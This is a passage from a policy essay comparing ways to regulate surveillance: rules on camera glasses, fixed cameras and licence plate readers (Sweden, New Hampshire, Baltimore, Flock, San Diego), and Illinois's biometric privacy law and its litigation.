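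Opposition had begun months earlier, after The New York Times reported the plan in February. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers to block it, and more than 70 advocacy groups asked Meta to drop it. Meta had already paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric consent law over an earlier feature that recognised faces in uploaded photographs.

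Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June, a day after WIRED's report. EFF noted that the company would not tell WIRED whether NameTag might return. In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that Meta was exploring several uses of facial recognition in the glasses, including help for visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Publicity therefore got the code removed but did not end the project, and no regulator's order prevents Meta from restoring the code in the United States.

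### Courthouse doors and European regulators

New York has the strictest American rule. Since 20 July 2026 nobody may take smart glasses, including those with prescription lenses, into any of the state's 1,240 courts, and visitors must hand them to uniformed staff at the entrance. The ban also covers lawyers and court employees. Barry (2026) wrote in *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* that it is meant to prevent secret recording that would violate the Civil Rights Law, which contains the 1903 statute. Philadelphia's courts had introduced a similar ban in March, and violators may be charged with contempt, according to 6abc's *Philadelphia Courts implement ban on smart/META AI eyeglasses* (2026).

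New York had restricted filming in courtrooms for nearly 75 years (The East Hampton Star, 2026), so the new rule only changes how officers enforce the existing one. An officer can see a raised phone but not a camera in a spectacle frame. *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings* (Andrus, 2026) reports that when members of Mark Zuckerberg's security team wore Meta's glasses at a California trial earlier in the year, the judge could only warn them that she would hold them in contempt if they recorded. A search at the door is more reliable than a warning if officers can recognise the glasses.

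Other places have also banned AI glasses, much as the beach resort banned Kodaks. *Some Places Have Already Banned AI Glasses* (Parvez, 2026) lists courtrooms, schools and theatres. The organisers of DEF CON, a hacker conference, have reportedly banned them too.

European authorities have gone further in their advice than in their binding rules. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position. On 13 October the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a non-binding *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Under the statement, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover a wearer who films for purely personal purposes and shares the result only with friends or family, but it does cover one who posts the video publicly. Makers remain responsible for their own data processing and should not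 rely on wearers to inform bystanders. The board also wants clear signals such as bright lights or sounds, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*.

The Netherlands may produce the first major court decision. On 19 November its data protection authority advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use at present. A week later Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, and they expect a ruling by 24 December. In Germany, HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. The German federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban in November for failing to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. Hamburg's parliament has called for the glasses to be banned on public transport and in swimming pools.

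EU governments are backing changes to the GDPR that Soares expects would make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings. Their text would drop a proposed unconditional right to object, so a company could in some circumstances continue despite an objection. Bystanders who never noticed the glasses would not know to object at all.

Outside the EU, Norway's government plans to appoint an expert group, and the country's consumer council has asked shops to stop selling camera glasses until the law is clear, according to CTV News. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, issued guidelines on 31 August calling for glasses to blur the faces of people who have not consented automatically and to have recording lights that users cannot disable. The government has ruled out an import ban, Thairath Online reported.

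### The argument for regulating the glasses

Supporters of a rule on the device can argue in three steps.

1. Nobody can consent to a recording, or refuse it, without knowing about it.
2. Bystanders and police cannot reliably detect recording by glasses, so a rule on wearers will catch few offenders.
3. A few companies make most of the glasses, so a rule on makers would reach most pairs.

It follows that the maker is the best person to regulate.

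Camera glasses often record bystanders without their consent. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that a bystander would first have to learn of the recording and then ask the wearer to delete it. But people do not consent to most street photographs either, and many legal systems allow them. Lack of consent alone therefore does not make glasses worse than other cameras. The additional reason is probably that they are so hard to notice.

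Detection therefore matters most. The criminal cases show that police catch some offenders, but nobody knows how many recordings go unnoticed. Detection also depends on the device's design. If Meta fitted a signal that most people noticed and understood, the argument for a ban would be much weaker, but there would still be good reason to require the signal.

The small number of companies making smart glasses favours a device rule for now. Snap and Amazon also sell them, and Apple, Samsung and Google are rumoured to be joining, but the list would still be short. Hidden cameras come from many more sellers. Euronews' *Meta smart glasses ban ignores Europe's wider surveillance threat* (2026) makes this objection, noting that Amazon would still sell a spying clock. A clock is a poor substitute for filming women in the street because it has to stay on a shelf, but a determined voyeur could use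 a smaller wearable camera. A sales ban would mainly stop casual users, who film because they are already wearing a camera.

### The argument for punishing misuse

Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*. She argues that people made similar complaints about cameras and then smartphones, and that anyone can livestream from a phone with no warning light. All 50 states already have laws on recording conversations, many from the 1960s. She also argues that existing rules can apply to smart glasses, since New York's courts forbid recording with phones as well as glasses. Banning the glasses, in her view, would take a useful tool from blind people and travellers to stop a minority of wearers from misusing them. In the longer term, she wants a comprehensive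 federal privacy law.

History supports her view well. The 1903 statute and the voyeurism laws, which punish uses and acts, have outlasted several generations of cameras, whereas the Saudi ban collapsed within a few years.

Her examples are weaker on detection. New York's courts added a rule on the device because their old rule on conduct was hard to enforce against people wearing camera glasses. Most of the state laws on recording conversations require only one participant's consent, so a man who films himself approaching a woman can give that consent himself. Voyeurism laws don't cover a wearer who merely learns a stranger's name, which a feature like NameTag could provide without publishing or even keeping a picture.

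Ambrose proposes one new restriction, on accessories that defeat the recording light, as American law already targets devices that jam GPS signals and many states target covers that hide licence plates from toll cameras. This hardware rule would protect people only while the glasses have a light, and Meta could remove the light from its next model. A legal duty to fit an effective signal would close that gap and still let blind people keep using the glasses.

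Such a duty could still cover the millions of pairs already in use, because Meta can alter its glasses through software updates. It changed how the recording light works this way twice in one summer, something Eastman could not do with a Kodak after he sold it. The Dutch groups have asked the Amsterdam court to order changes to existing glasses as well as a halt to sales.

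## Rules on fixed cameras and licence plate readers

A street camera needs a pole, a power supply and the site owner's permission, so governments have more chances to control it than a pair of camera glasses. They can require a permit before anyone switches the camera on, publish a code of practice for its operator, make a council approve the purchase, limit how long the operator keeps recordings, or cancel the contract and take the camera down.

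### Sweden's permit

For decades Sweden required many camera operators to get a permit before using a camera. The permit authority weighed the need for the camera against people's interest in not being watched, and it could attach conditions to its approval. Lawmakers later dropped the requirement for most private operators because they judged it incompatible with the GDPR. The police were also exempt, so the requirement still covered municipalities, regions and other bodies with public tasks.

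The Swedish Government's *Kamerabevakning i brottsbekämpning och annan offentlig verksamhet* (2025), a bill on camera surveillance, proposed ending the duty for them too. An official inquiry had found that applicants waited about eight months on average for a decision, and often up to a year. Preparing an application could take another several months, and an appeal could add years. Some municipalities did not apply for cameras they thought they needed. Parliament approved the change, which took effect on 1 April 2025, according to the Riksdag's *Extended opportunities to use video surveillance in law enforcement*.

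Operators now make the assessment themselves. They must document it and list their cameras before surveillance starts, according to IMY, the Swedish privacy regulator. Under the bill, they must also repeat it before any significant change that makes the surveillance more intrusive, which could include installing new software on an old camera.

The government argued that privacy would remain well protected, because an operator who would have been refused a permit still may not use the camera. The parliamentary ombudsman and the campaign group Civil Rights Defenders objected. The ombudsman saw a clear risk that operators who want cameras will give too little weight to other people's privacy. The legal test is the same, but breaches are now harder to detect because the regulator no longer sees each application before the camera goes up. It has to ask for the operator's list instead, and the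 government decided against making operators report new cameras. Police need not keep a list. The same reform let the police and the Security Service use plate recognition across the country without weighing the interests each time.

The permit was an obstacle to cameras because it took so long to get, and the delay also gave municipalities a reason to complain about it. The permit might have survived if the regulator had worked faster, and several critics of the bill asked the government to try speeding up the process first.

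### Britain's code of practice

Britain chose a much lighter rule. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 required the Home Secretary to publish a code for surveillance cameras, which first appeared in 2013. Under its 12 principles, operators should have a legitimate purpose, be open about their cameras and delete pictures they no longer need. Police forces and councils in England and Wales must "have regard to" the code, while shops and landlords can adopt it voluntarily. Nobody can prosecute or sue an authority merely for departing from it, though a court may take the failure into account.

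The code outlived a government bill that would have abolished it, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. But the code forbids so little that few people have a reason to fight it. Binding orders came under data protection law instead. In 2013 the ICO ordered Hertfordshire police to stop using plate cameras that recorded every car entering or leaving the small town of Royston, unless the force could justify them.

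### New Hampshire's three minutes

A licence plate reader can check each passing plate against a list of wanted vehicles, and it can store the plate, time and place so that police can search the records later. A limit on storage shrinks the searchable record without affecting the checks.

New Hampshire has one of the shortest limits anywhere on how long police can keep licence plate data. The state banned plate scanners in 2007, with a few exceptions (New Hampshire General Court, *Use of Automated Number Plate Scanning Devices Prohibited*, 2009). In 2014, supporters of police use offered to keep plate data for only three minutes, but the state House refused and voted 214 to 135 not to take up the subject again that year (Vermont Public, *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule*, 2014).

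Legislators accepted the readers in 2016, with the three-minute limit. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police must destroy each record within three minutes so that nobody can recover it. They may keep a record if the reader's alarm led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or if it identified a vehicle sought in a missing-person or wanted-person broadcast. An officer must confirm a match by eye before stopping a car. The attorney general may audit the devices. If an agency repeatedly breaks the rules, the justice department can ask a court to ban it from using the devices.

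The number of records a reader holds is roughly

records held = vehicles per minute × minutes kept.

A licence plate reader that scans 10,000 vehicles a day, or about seven a minute, holds about 21 records at a time under New Hampshire's three-minute limit. If police kept the records for 30 days, Flock's standard setting, the same reader would hold 300,000. The camera and software would be the same, but only the 30-day records could show where a car had been last week.

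The rule makes plate readers less useful to the police. A reader in New Hampshire can still detect a stolen car that drives past, but a detective who learns on Monday about a burglary on Saturday has no plate records to search.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Number Plate Scanning Device* also limits the hardware. It defines a reader as a device on a vehicle that an officer attends and operates, so it does not authorize police to use a network of unattended readers on poles.

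Both sections expire on 1 January 2027, but this probably wouldn't give police more freedom. A separate law, the New Hampshire General Court's *Highway Regulation, Protection and Control Regulations*, forbids the state and its towns to conduct surveillance on public roads unless a statute specifically authorises it or they are investigating a particular offence. Without the 2016 law, police would seem to lose their authorisation along with their limits. Supporters of the technology would therefore need to win a vote to keep it. In California, by contrast, police gained freedom when the moratorium on body camera recognition ended. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059* (2026) would cancel the expiry, and a House committee scheduled a hearing on the bill in February.

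### Baltimore's aerial cameras

Baltimore's police also promised to limit how long they would keep recordings, but they did not keep that promise. In August 2016 news reports revealed that the force had been watching the city from planes for months. A public outcry ended the flights. In December 2019 the police commissioner announced that the flights would resume, this time with public meetings and a contract approved by the city.

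For six months in 2020 the planes photographed around 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day, weather permitting. They took one picture a second, and each person appeared as a single pixel. Analysts at a contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, started from a crime scene and followed the pixels backwards and forwards in time. The contract also let them add pictures from street cameras and data from plate readers.

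The commissioner had told the city's spending board that the contractor would delete unanalysed images after 45 days. The Policing Project, a research group at New York University that audited the programme, found that the contractor kept everything for the first three months. After that, it kept a whole day's images if police had asked about a crime on that day and the planes had captured something relevant. Police asked so often that the contractor kept the images from most days, which nobody outside the programme could have noticed without an audit.

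Local activists sued. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, ruled eight to seven that searching the aerial data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

The majority started from *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a suspect's mobile phone location records. The Court distinguished following someone briefly, which police could always do, from reconstructing all of a person's movements over time. The majority put Baltimore's surveillance flights in the second category because the police had recorded everyone in advance and could later look back at anyone who interested them.

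The city replied that the pictures showed only anonymous dots and that each track ended at sunset. A lower court had agreed, citing earlier rulings that allowed cameras on poles and photographs from aircraft. The majority answered that most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst can find the same dot again the next morning. It also cited research on 1.5 million phone users, in which four randomly chosen location points were enough to single out 95% of them. The re-identification argument is persuasive, since the programme would have been useless to detectives if the dots had stayed anonymous.

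The planes had already stopped by then. A new mayor opposed them, the city ended the contract in February 2021, and the contractor deleted all but 14.2% of the images. When a judge asked whether the flights could restart, the city's lawyer answered, "Not under this Mayor." But the police had already brought the planes back once, and the majority pointed out that the mayor could change and that no law prevented the flights from resuming.

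A constitutional ruling remains in force after an election, which makes it stronger than either of the city's own decisions to stop. But it regulates access to the data and does not ban the cameras. It also leaves judges with the hard question of how dense a network of plate readers can become before police need a warrant to search it. Each reader records a car only where the reader stands, so one outside a bank reveals far less about people's movements than Baltimore's planes did. Readers at every junction would reveal almost as much.

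### How installed cameras gain functions

About a decade ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, which the city's Sustainability Department had proposed as a source of data on traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, an immigrant rights group in the campaign against the cameras. In 2018 detectives began using the footage, notably after a fatal shooting. Residents objected, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off.

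The core of the added-function argument for regulating hardware is that equipment can gain new uses after it is installed. A traffic counter became a police camera without anyone installing a new sensor. A camera records far more than its first purpose requires, and adding a purpose later costs little and changes nothing that people in the street can see. Officials who judge a camera only by its proposed purpose therefore approve uses they have not considered. On this view, they should ask what the equipment could do, in anyone's hands, during the years it will stay up.

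Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells plate readers and software to police departments, local governments and private customers, and says more than 5,000 communities use its products. Agencies can search data from cameras in other participating communities, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). A town's readers can therefore gain a function when a distant police department joins the network, even if the town changes nothing.

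New software can add uses to existing cameras. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Ars Technica that users can now search Flock's cameras for keywords and people as well as plates. He also said the US Border Patrol uses AI to scan plate data for driving patterns it considers suspicious. A council that approved a tool for finding stolen cars may not have expected either use.

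Applied strictly, though, the argument would have a city refuse most cameras, since almost any camera could become a surveillance tool, even one that counts cars for a bus timetable. New Hampshire's statute suggests a way around this problem. It bans readers that can photograph the people in a car and requires police to destroy nearly all the data, which leaves little for a later software update to work with. Baltimore's limits were weaker because they relied on the city to restrain itself. Its contract limited images to one pixel per person, but the cameras could have taken sharper ones.

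### The cancellations of 2026

Austin, Cambridge in Massachusetts and Eugene in Oregon had dropped Flock before the summer of 2026. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Secure Justice, an Oakland nonprofit that opposes mass surveillance, has counted more than 200 municipal terminations since 2021, including more than 90 in August 2026. The August figure was about four times July's. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, also started its own database in August, according to *Institute for Justice Unveils New Database Tracking Cancelations* (King, 2026), so opposition was coming from both left and right.

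The count in Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and decisions not to renew, and it dates each by the vote or announcement, not by the day the cameras were turned off. Some cameras stayed on after that date. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests. The tracker also covers only one company, so a city that replaced Flock with Motorola Solutions or Axon, which also sell plate readers, would be listed as a termination even though it still had plate readers.

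Flock's spokesperson told reporters in August that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. Secure Justice had recorded 165 cancellations that year by then. If the ratio covered all of them, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new communities in eight months, a third of its stated total. The company may have grown that fast, or it may have left out cities that ended a contract early. It did not publish the number of new customers. Even by Secure Justice's count, the 214 places that had left by the end of August are equal to only about 4% of the communities Flock says it serves.

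Four of the largest decisions limit different things.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | In July police declined to renew their Flock contract | A new contract with Flock or a rival |
| Texas | On 28 August the governor barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras | Cities and counties can use their own money |
| Florida | On 31 August the transport department barred all plate readers on state highways | Readers on city and county roads |
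| San Diego | On 16 November the council ended police authority to use plate readers and camera streetlights | The council can authorise them again |

Florida's rule applies to the technology, whichever company supplies it. A few days before the rule, Governor Ron DeSantis said that people's car journeys were "none of the government's damn business". Several sheriffs then cancelled their Flock contracts, and many of them stopped using the cameras on any road, which the state had not required. The Texas order, as Smalley describes it, names Flock, so a state agency could presumably buy plate readers from another company.

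The Texas decision came just before the Texas Tribune reported how the state had paid for its cameras. A state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance and spent it on a large network of Flock readers, so local voters had little chance to object. El Paso and several smaller places ended their contracts after the governor's order.

Los Angeles police objected mainly to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data. Their decision followed an audit by the city's inspector general, which alleged that in two months the department had investigated 161 car owners because Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of flags, but each false flag can lead police to stop a driver who has done nothing wrong. In early September a police spokesperson said the department was still negotiating with Flock, so the refusal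 could be a bargaining position. Since July, the Police Commission has required public input and its own vote before any new plate reader contract.

### San Diego's second shutdown

San Diego returned to street cameras within a few years of switching off its first set. It has had a contract with Flock since 2023, and police came to use 500 streetlight cameras coupled with Flock's plate readers. The new system had a sixth as many cameras as the old one but much more capable software.

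By 2026 San Diego also had a Trust Ordinance, which it had lacked when it bought the old streetlights. Under the ordinance, the council reviews police surveillance technologies every year and can cancel or change its approval. The council kept the licence plate readers in its 2025 review. A year later, three members who had voted for them switched their votes, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Two did so after learning that internal affairs investigators had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship.

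Investigators had used plate data in six cases of alleged employee misconduct. The police department responded that its policy allowed this because it did not restrict the readers to criminal investigations. If the department is right, the council had approved a policy allowing the use that shocked its members. This new use of the data required no new software.

The council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end police use of the readers, and 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras. It let police keep dozens of other technologies. Mayor Todd Gloria had already said he would not use his veto. By noon the next day, all officers had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. Flock confirmed that week that it had disconnected its services. Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, agreed to remove them at no cost to the city. Police keep any data they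 had already saved as evidence.

San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut down a mounted plate reader network. The annual review made this easier because opponents did not have to get the question onto the agenda. But the same process allows a future council to approve another network, and the city's history shows that this can happen quickly. Removing the hardware at least makes it slower and more expensive to restore the network than if the cameras had only been disconnected.

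### Whether infrastructure is the right target

Supporters of regulating infrastructure say that it is visible, costly and local. People can see a camera on a pole but not a model on a server. Cameras cost money to buy and maintain, and a legislature can cut that budget. Residents can also petition their local council about them. The wave of cancellations supports this view. Residents with no technical training objected to the cameras on their streets, and within months hundreds of local officials had voted on them.

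Each of the three claims has exceptions, however. Baltimore's planes flew for months before the public heard of them, and San Diego's own police didn't notice the cameras in the streetlights. A philanthropic foundation offered to pay for Baltimore's 2020 flights, so the city's taxpayers had no cost to object to, and the insurance tax had much the same effect in Texas. A local vote also has limited reach, because residents of a city that cancels its Flock contract still appear in the network's database whenever they drive past another member's reader. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, counters that every departure leaves the remaining agencies with fewer cameras to search. That is true, but the loss to the network is still small, at about 4%.

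These exceptions support better rules on infrastructure, such as a duty to disclose who pays for it, more than they support leaving it unregulated. They do show that putting a camera in plain view is not enough, and that somebody also has to publish what it does and who can search its data.

Privacy scholars argue that the law reacts to large, sudden invasions of privacy but ignores small ones, which they call "privacy nicks". People get used to each nick, and because courts and legislators rely on ordinary expectations as their standard, the law then tolerates a little more. For example, people once found security cameras outrageous but now see them as normal. The *Kyllo* test has a similar effect, since it gives police more freedom to use a device as it becomes common. If the scholars are right, the public will no longer object by the time the harm is clear, so legislatures should limit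 cameras early and forbid some uses outright.

The scholars expected people to get used to plate readers, as they had to security cameras, despite some resistance. The cancellations count against a strong version of this theory, because people who had lived beside the readers for years turned against them. Reports of officers misusing the data and fear of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown seem to be among the reasons. A weaker version still fits San Diego, where the council voted to drop the readers at the centre of the scandal but renewed dozens of lesser-known tools at the same meeting.

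### What police would lose

Police say that cameras help them solve serious crimes, and the evidence for this is better than critics sometimes admit. Matthew Ashby's 2017 study examined 251,195 crimes that British Transport Police recorded on the railways from 2011 to 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and judged it useful in 29% of all cases, a substantial share. Useful footage was associated with a higher chance of solving almost every type of crime. Railways have unusually many cameras, and easy cases may be more likely to have good footage, so the figures probably overstate what a camera would add on an ordinary street.

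The Swedish Government adds that quick access to camera pictures was decisive in investigating the 2017 terror attack in Stockholm, and that footage can replace testimony when witnesses are too frightened to speak. Removing cameras can also remove evidence against the police. In San Diego, streetlight cameras recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and prosecutors used the pictures to convict the deputy.

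Cameras do less to prevent crime. The research that the Swedish Government reviewed found no general preventive effect in city centres. It found signs of an effect in residential areas and on planned crimes such as drug dealing, mostly where cameras were combined with measures such as guards or better lighting. Cameras are therefore unlikely to deter much street violence.

The evidence on solved crimes concerns footage that police collected from a known place after a known crime. It does not show that detectives need a searchable record of everyone's car journeys, shared among thousands of agencies. Baltimore tested something closer to that with its aerial programme, which contributed to about 200 cases, about 150 of them still open in early 2021. The city judged the results mixed. Plate readers may do better, because a plate identifies a car far more reliably than a pixel in aerial footage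 identifies a person. Counting the cases in which police searched the database would not show whether they do, since police might have solved some of those cases without it.

Legislators could therefore compromise by letting police keep cameras and live checks for stolen cars while limiting storage and sharing, which turn separate cameras into a tracking system. New Hampshire came close to the strictest version of this approach. A storage limit of a few days would give detectives most of the footage they ask for soon after a crime, but leave too little data to reconstruct a month of someone's movements.

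### Cameras the council does not own

The main objection to all these rules is that they apply to public bodies, while shops, landlords and homeowners can keep filming. Flock sells to private customers, so a neighbourhood association can run licence plate readers in a city whose council has cancelled its own Flock contract. New Orleans police got live facial recognition through a network of private cameras. Sweden's permit requirement stopped covering most private operators years before the government abolished it.

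Private cameras are only a partial substitute for police cameras. Their owners can refuse to share footage, and a detective who has to visit 40 shops cannot easily follow a car across a city. The cameras become a good substitute when a company joins them into a searchable network and gives police an account. A rule on infrastructure should therefore cover police access to such networks as well as the cameras themselves, for instance by requiring a council's approval before police may search any outside network.

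Even New Hampshire's law may not cover private fixed plate readers. It restricts plate readers to police officers, but it defines a reader as a device on a vehicle that an officer operates. A fixed reader at the gate of a private estate arguably falls outside that definition, and the state's ban on road surveillance applies only to the state and its towns. If so, the three-minute limit on keeping records would not apply to the estate.

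## Rules on biometric data

New Hampshire's limits on plate readers apply to the police and may not cover a reader at the gate of a private estate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) instead applies to private companies and exempts state and local agencies. It covers biometric data, which are body measurements that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or a face template. The act does not restrict which scanners or software a company may buy, but it requires the company to get people's permission before collecting their data.

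Legislators were mainly concerned with purchases. In their findings, they cited trials of finger scanners at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. They reasoned that someone can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

### What a company has to do

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a Chicago bakery that wants its workers to clock in by fingerprint must first tell each of them in writing that it is collecting the fingerprint, why, and how long it will keep and use it. Each worker must then sign a release, which the act has expressly allowed to be signed electronically since 2024. The bakery must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the original purpose is over or within three years of the worker's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

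The bakery may not sell its workers' fingerprints, even if the workers agree. It may pass them to a payroll firm if the workers consent. Without consent, it may share them only in a few cases, such as under a warrant.

A worker can sue the bakery for breaking these rules and recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher. The court can also make the bakery pay the worker's legal fees and order it to stop breaking the rules.

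The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour. Software that tracks people by their clothing is therefore outside the act, and so, apparently, is software that recognises them by their walk. Courts have, however, let people sue over face templates computed from photographs, most notably in the case against Facebook.

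### A thumbprint at an amusement park

Few people used the act before 2015, and it was unclear whether someone who had lost nothing could sue. The case that settled this began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to a Six Flags park in Gurnee, Illinois. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and staff asked him to scan his thumb to complete it. When she asked for the paperwork, he told her there was none because the park did "it all by fingerprint now". She sued on his behalf. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no injury, and an appeals court agreed that a technical violation alone was not enough.

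In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's decision. The justices held that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act gives people a right to control their biometric data, so a company that skips the required notice or release has already injured them. They also noted that the act can be enforced only through private lawsuits. If people had to wait for a measurable loss before suing, a company could ignore the act until somebody misused the data, when the harm could no longer be undone. The justices expected compliance to cost companies little compared with the harm that misuse could cause.

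New federal court cases under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, according to *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025).

### The $17 billion time clock

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where she had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the computers. She sued, and the courts had to decide whether a company that collects fingerprints without permission breaks the law once per worker or once per scan. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission.

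White Castle had warned the court that Cothron might represent as many as 9,500 current and former workers, and that damages might then exceed $17 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). The estimate can be checked, because

total damages = workers × violations per worker × damages per violation.

White Castle's $17 billion figure is plausible. At $1,000 a violation, it implies about 1,800 violations per worker. Justice Overstreet, dissenting, calculated that an employee who clocks in and out each day and for one meal break makes more than 1,000 scans a year, so 1,800 violations would take less than two years.

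Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, as does one that repeatedly passes the data to the same recipient. For an employer with 9,500 workers, this greatly reduces the number of possible violations.

| Violations per worker | Total at $1,000 each | Total at $5,000 each |
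|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about a year of scans) | $9.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 1 (collection only) | $9.5 million | $47.5 million |
| 2 (collection, plus sharing with one vendor) | $19 million | $95 million |

Maatman, Schaller and Garippo (2025), in *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*, describe the new maximum as one payment of $1,000 or $5,000 per worker. They work for Duane Morris, a law firm that advises companies on these cases. But the amendment's wording seems to allow a second payment if the employer also shared the fingerprint, as in the last row.

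White Castle was unlikely to pay $17 billion. The court noted that judges can award less than the full amount and that nothing in the act authorises damages that would destroy a business. But the threat of such large damages gave companies a strong reason to settle. In the first BIPA case to reach a verdict, a jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers by scanning their fingerprints at its gates. Damages of $5,000 per driver came to $228 million. The judge threw out the award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,640 per driver before legal fees.

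The amendment did not specify whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. Most federal trial judges decided that it did not, and one who had ruled the other way changed her mind. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, overruled them in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times, which could have brought him $7.5 million. After the ruling he can recover at most $5,000, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The judges reasoned that the legislature had changed only the remedies, not the companies' duties, and that Illinois law applies such changes to pending cases. The Illinois Supreme Court has the last word on state law and could still disagree, as Levenfeld Pearlstein's *A Major Court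 Win for Businesses* (2026) cautions.

New filings had already fallen 65% by then, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. These figures come from Duane Morris and appear in *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*, an article from a manufacturers' association that had lobbied for the amendment. Both organisations have an interest in crediting the amendment, but the timing supports that explanation. Some of the decline may have another cause, since many employers had presumably asked their workers to sign the form after six years of publicity.

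The amendment reduced the legal risk for small employers far more than for large consumer companies. Under the old counting, a year of unauthorised scans at the 50-person bakery could have cost it $50 million. The bakery now risks $50,000, or perhaps double that if it shared the data, which may be too little to interest a class action lawyer. An app that scans the faces of a million Illinois users without permission still faces at least $1 billion in damages.

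The act's duties on companies have changed much less than its penalties. Eighteen years after it passed, a company still needs the same notice, release and retention policy. Plaintiffs have also applied the act's wording to products that nobody sold in 2008. Levenfeld Pearlstein cites a recent complaint against Fireflies.AI, whose software records and transcribes meetings, over the voices of participants who had never signed up for the software.

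### Which companies people sued

Fensom and colleagues, who work for the economics consultancy Analysis Group, classified 909 BIPA cases filed in federal courts between January 2015 and September 2024. Fingerprints featured in 52% of the cases, face geometry in 40%, hand geometry in 11%, voiceprints in 7% and iris scans in 1%, and some cases involved more than one. Workers brought 58% of the cases, and 83% of those concerned fingerprints, so nearly half of all the cases were about fingerprint scanners at work.

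Manufacturing and retail together accounted for 44% of the cases, but that figure overstates how many factories were involved. Of the 240 manufacturing cases, 100 were in computer equipment, mostly against companies that supply biometric systems. Without them, manufacturing and retail would make up about a third. The sample also leaves out lawsuits that stayed in state court, where most BIPA class actions begin, so it may underrepresent small local employers.

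The consumer cases were closer to what people usually mean by AI surveillance. Face geometry featured in 84% of them. They concerned products such as apps for trying on glasses or makeup virtually and software that monitors students during online exams.

Critics of the act have a good case about the time clocks. A fingerprint clock does verification, checking each worker against that worker's own stored print. The workers knew they were putting a finger on a scanner, and most plaintiffs did not need to show that anyone had misused the data. A spokesman for Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse, a group that campaigned for the amendment, called BIPA a "lawsuit generation machine". Defenders of the act can reply that companies could have avoided the lawsuits with a notice, a signed form and a published policy, and that the act was more than ten years old when most of the lawsuits were filed. This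 is a good defence of the duties, but it does little to justify damages for every scan.

BIPA does not cover government agencies, which have the most power over the people they identify. An Illinois resident can sue a bakery under the act over a thumbprint, but not a police force that keeps a gallery of faces. Fensom and colleagues suggest that iris scans are rare in the lawsuits because governments are the main users, for instance at borders and in policing. The act also exempts banks covered by federal financial privacy law, and contractors while they are working for a state or local agency. Judges have read the contractor exemption narrowly. In August 2025 a federal judge rejected Union Pacific's argument that it was exempt because it worked with Chicago's commuter rail system, according to Bloomberg Law's *Union Pacific Stuck With Truckers’ Biometric Privacy Lawsuit* (2025).

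### Where permission is impossible

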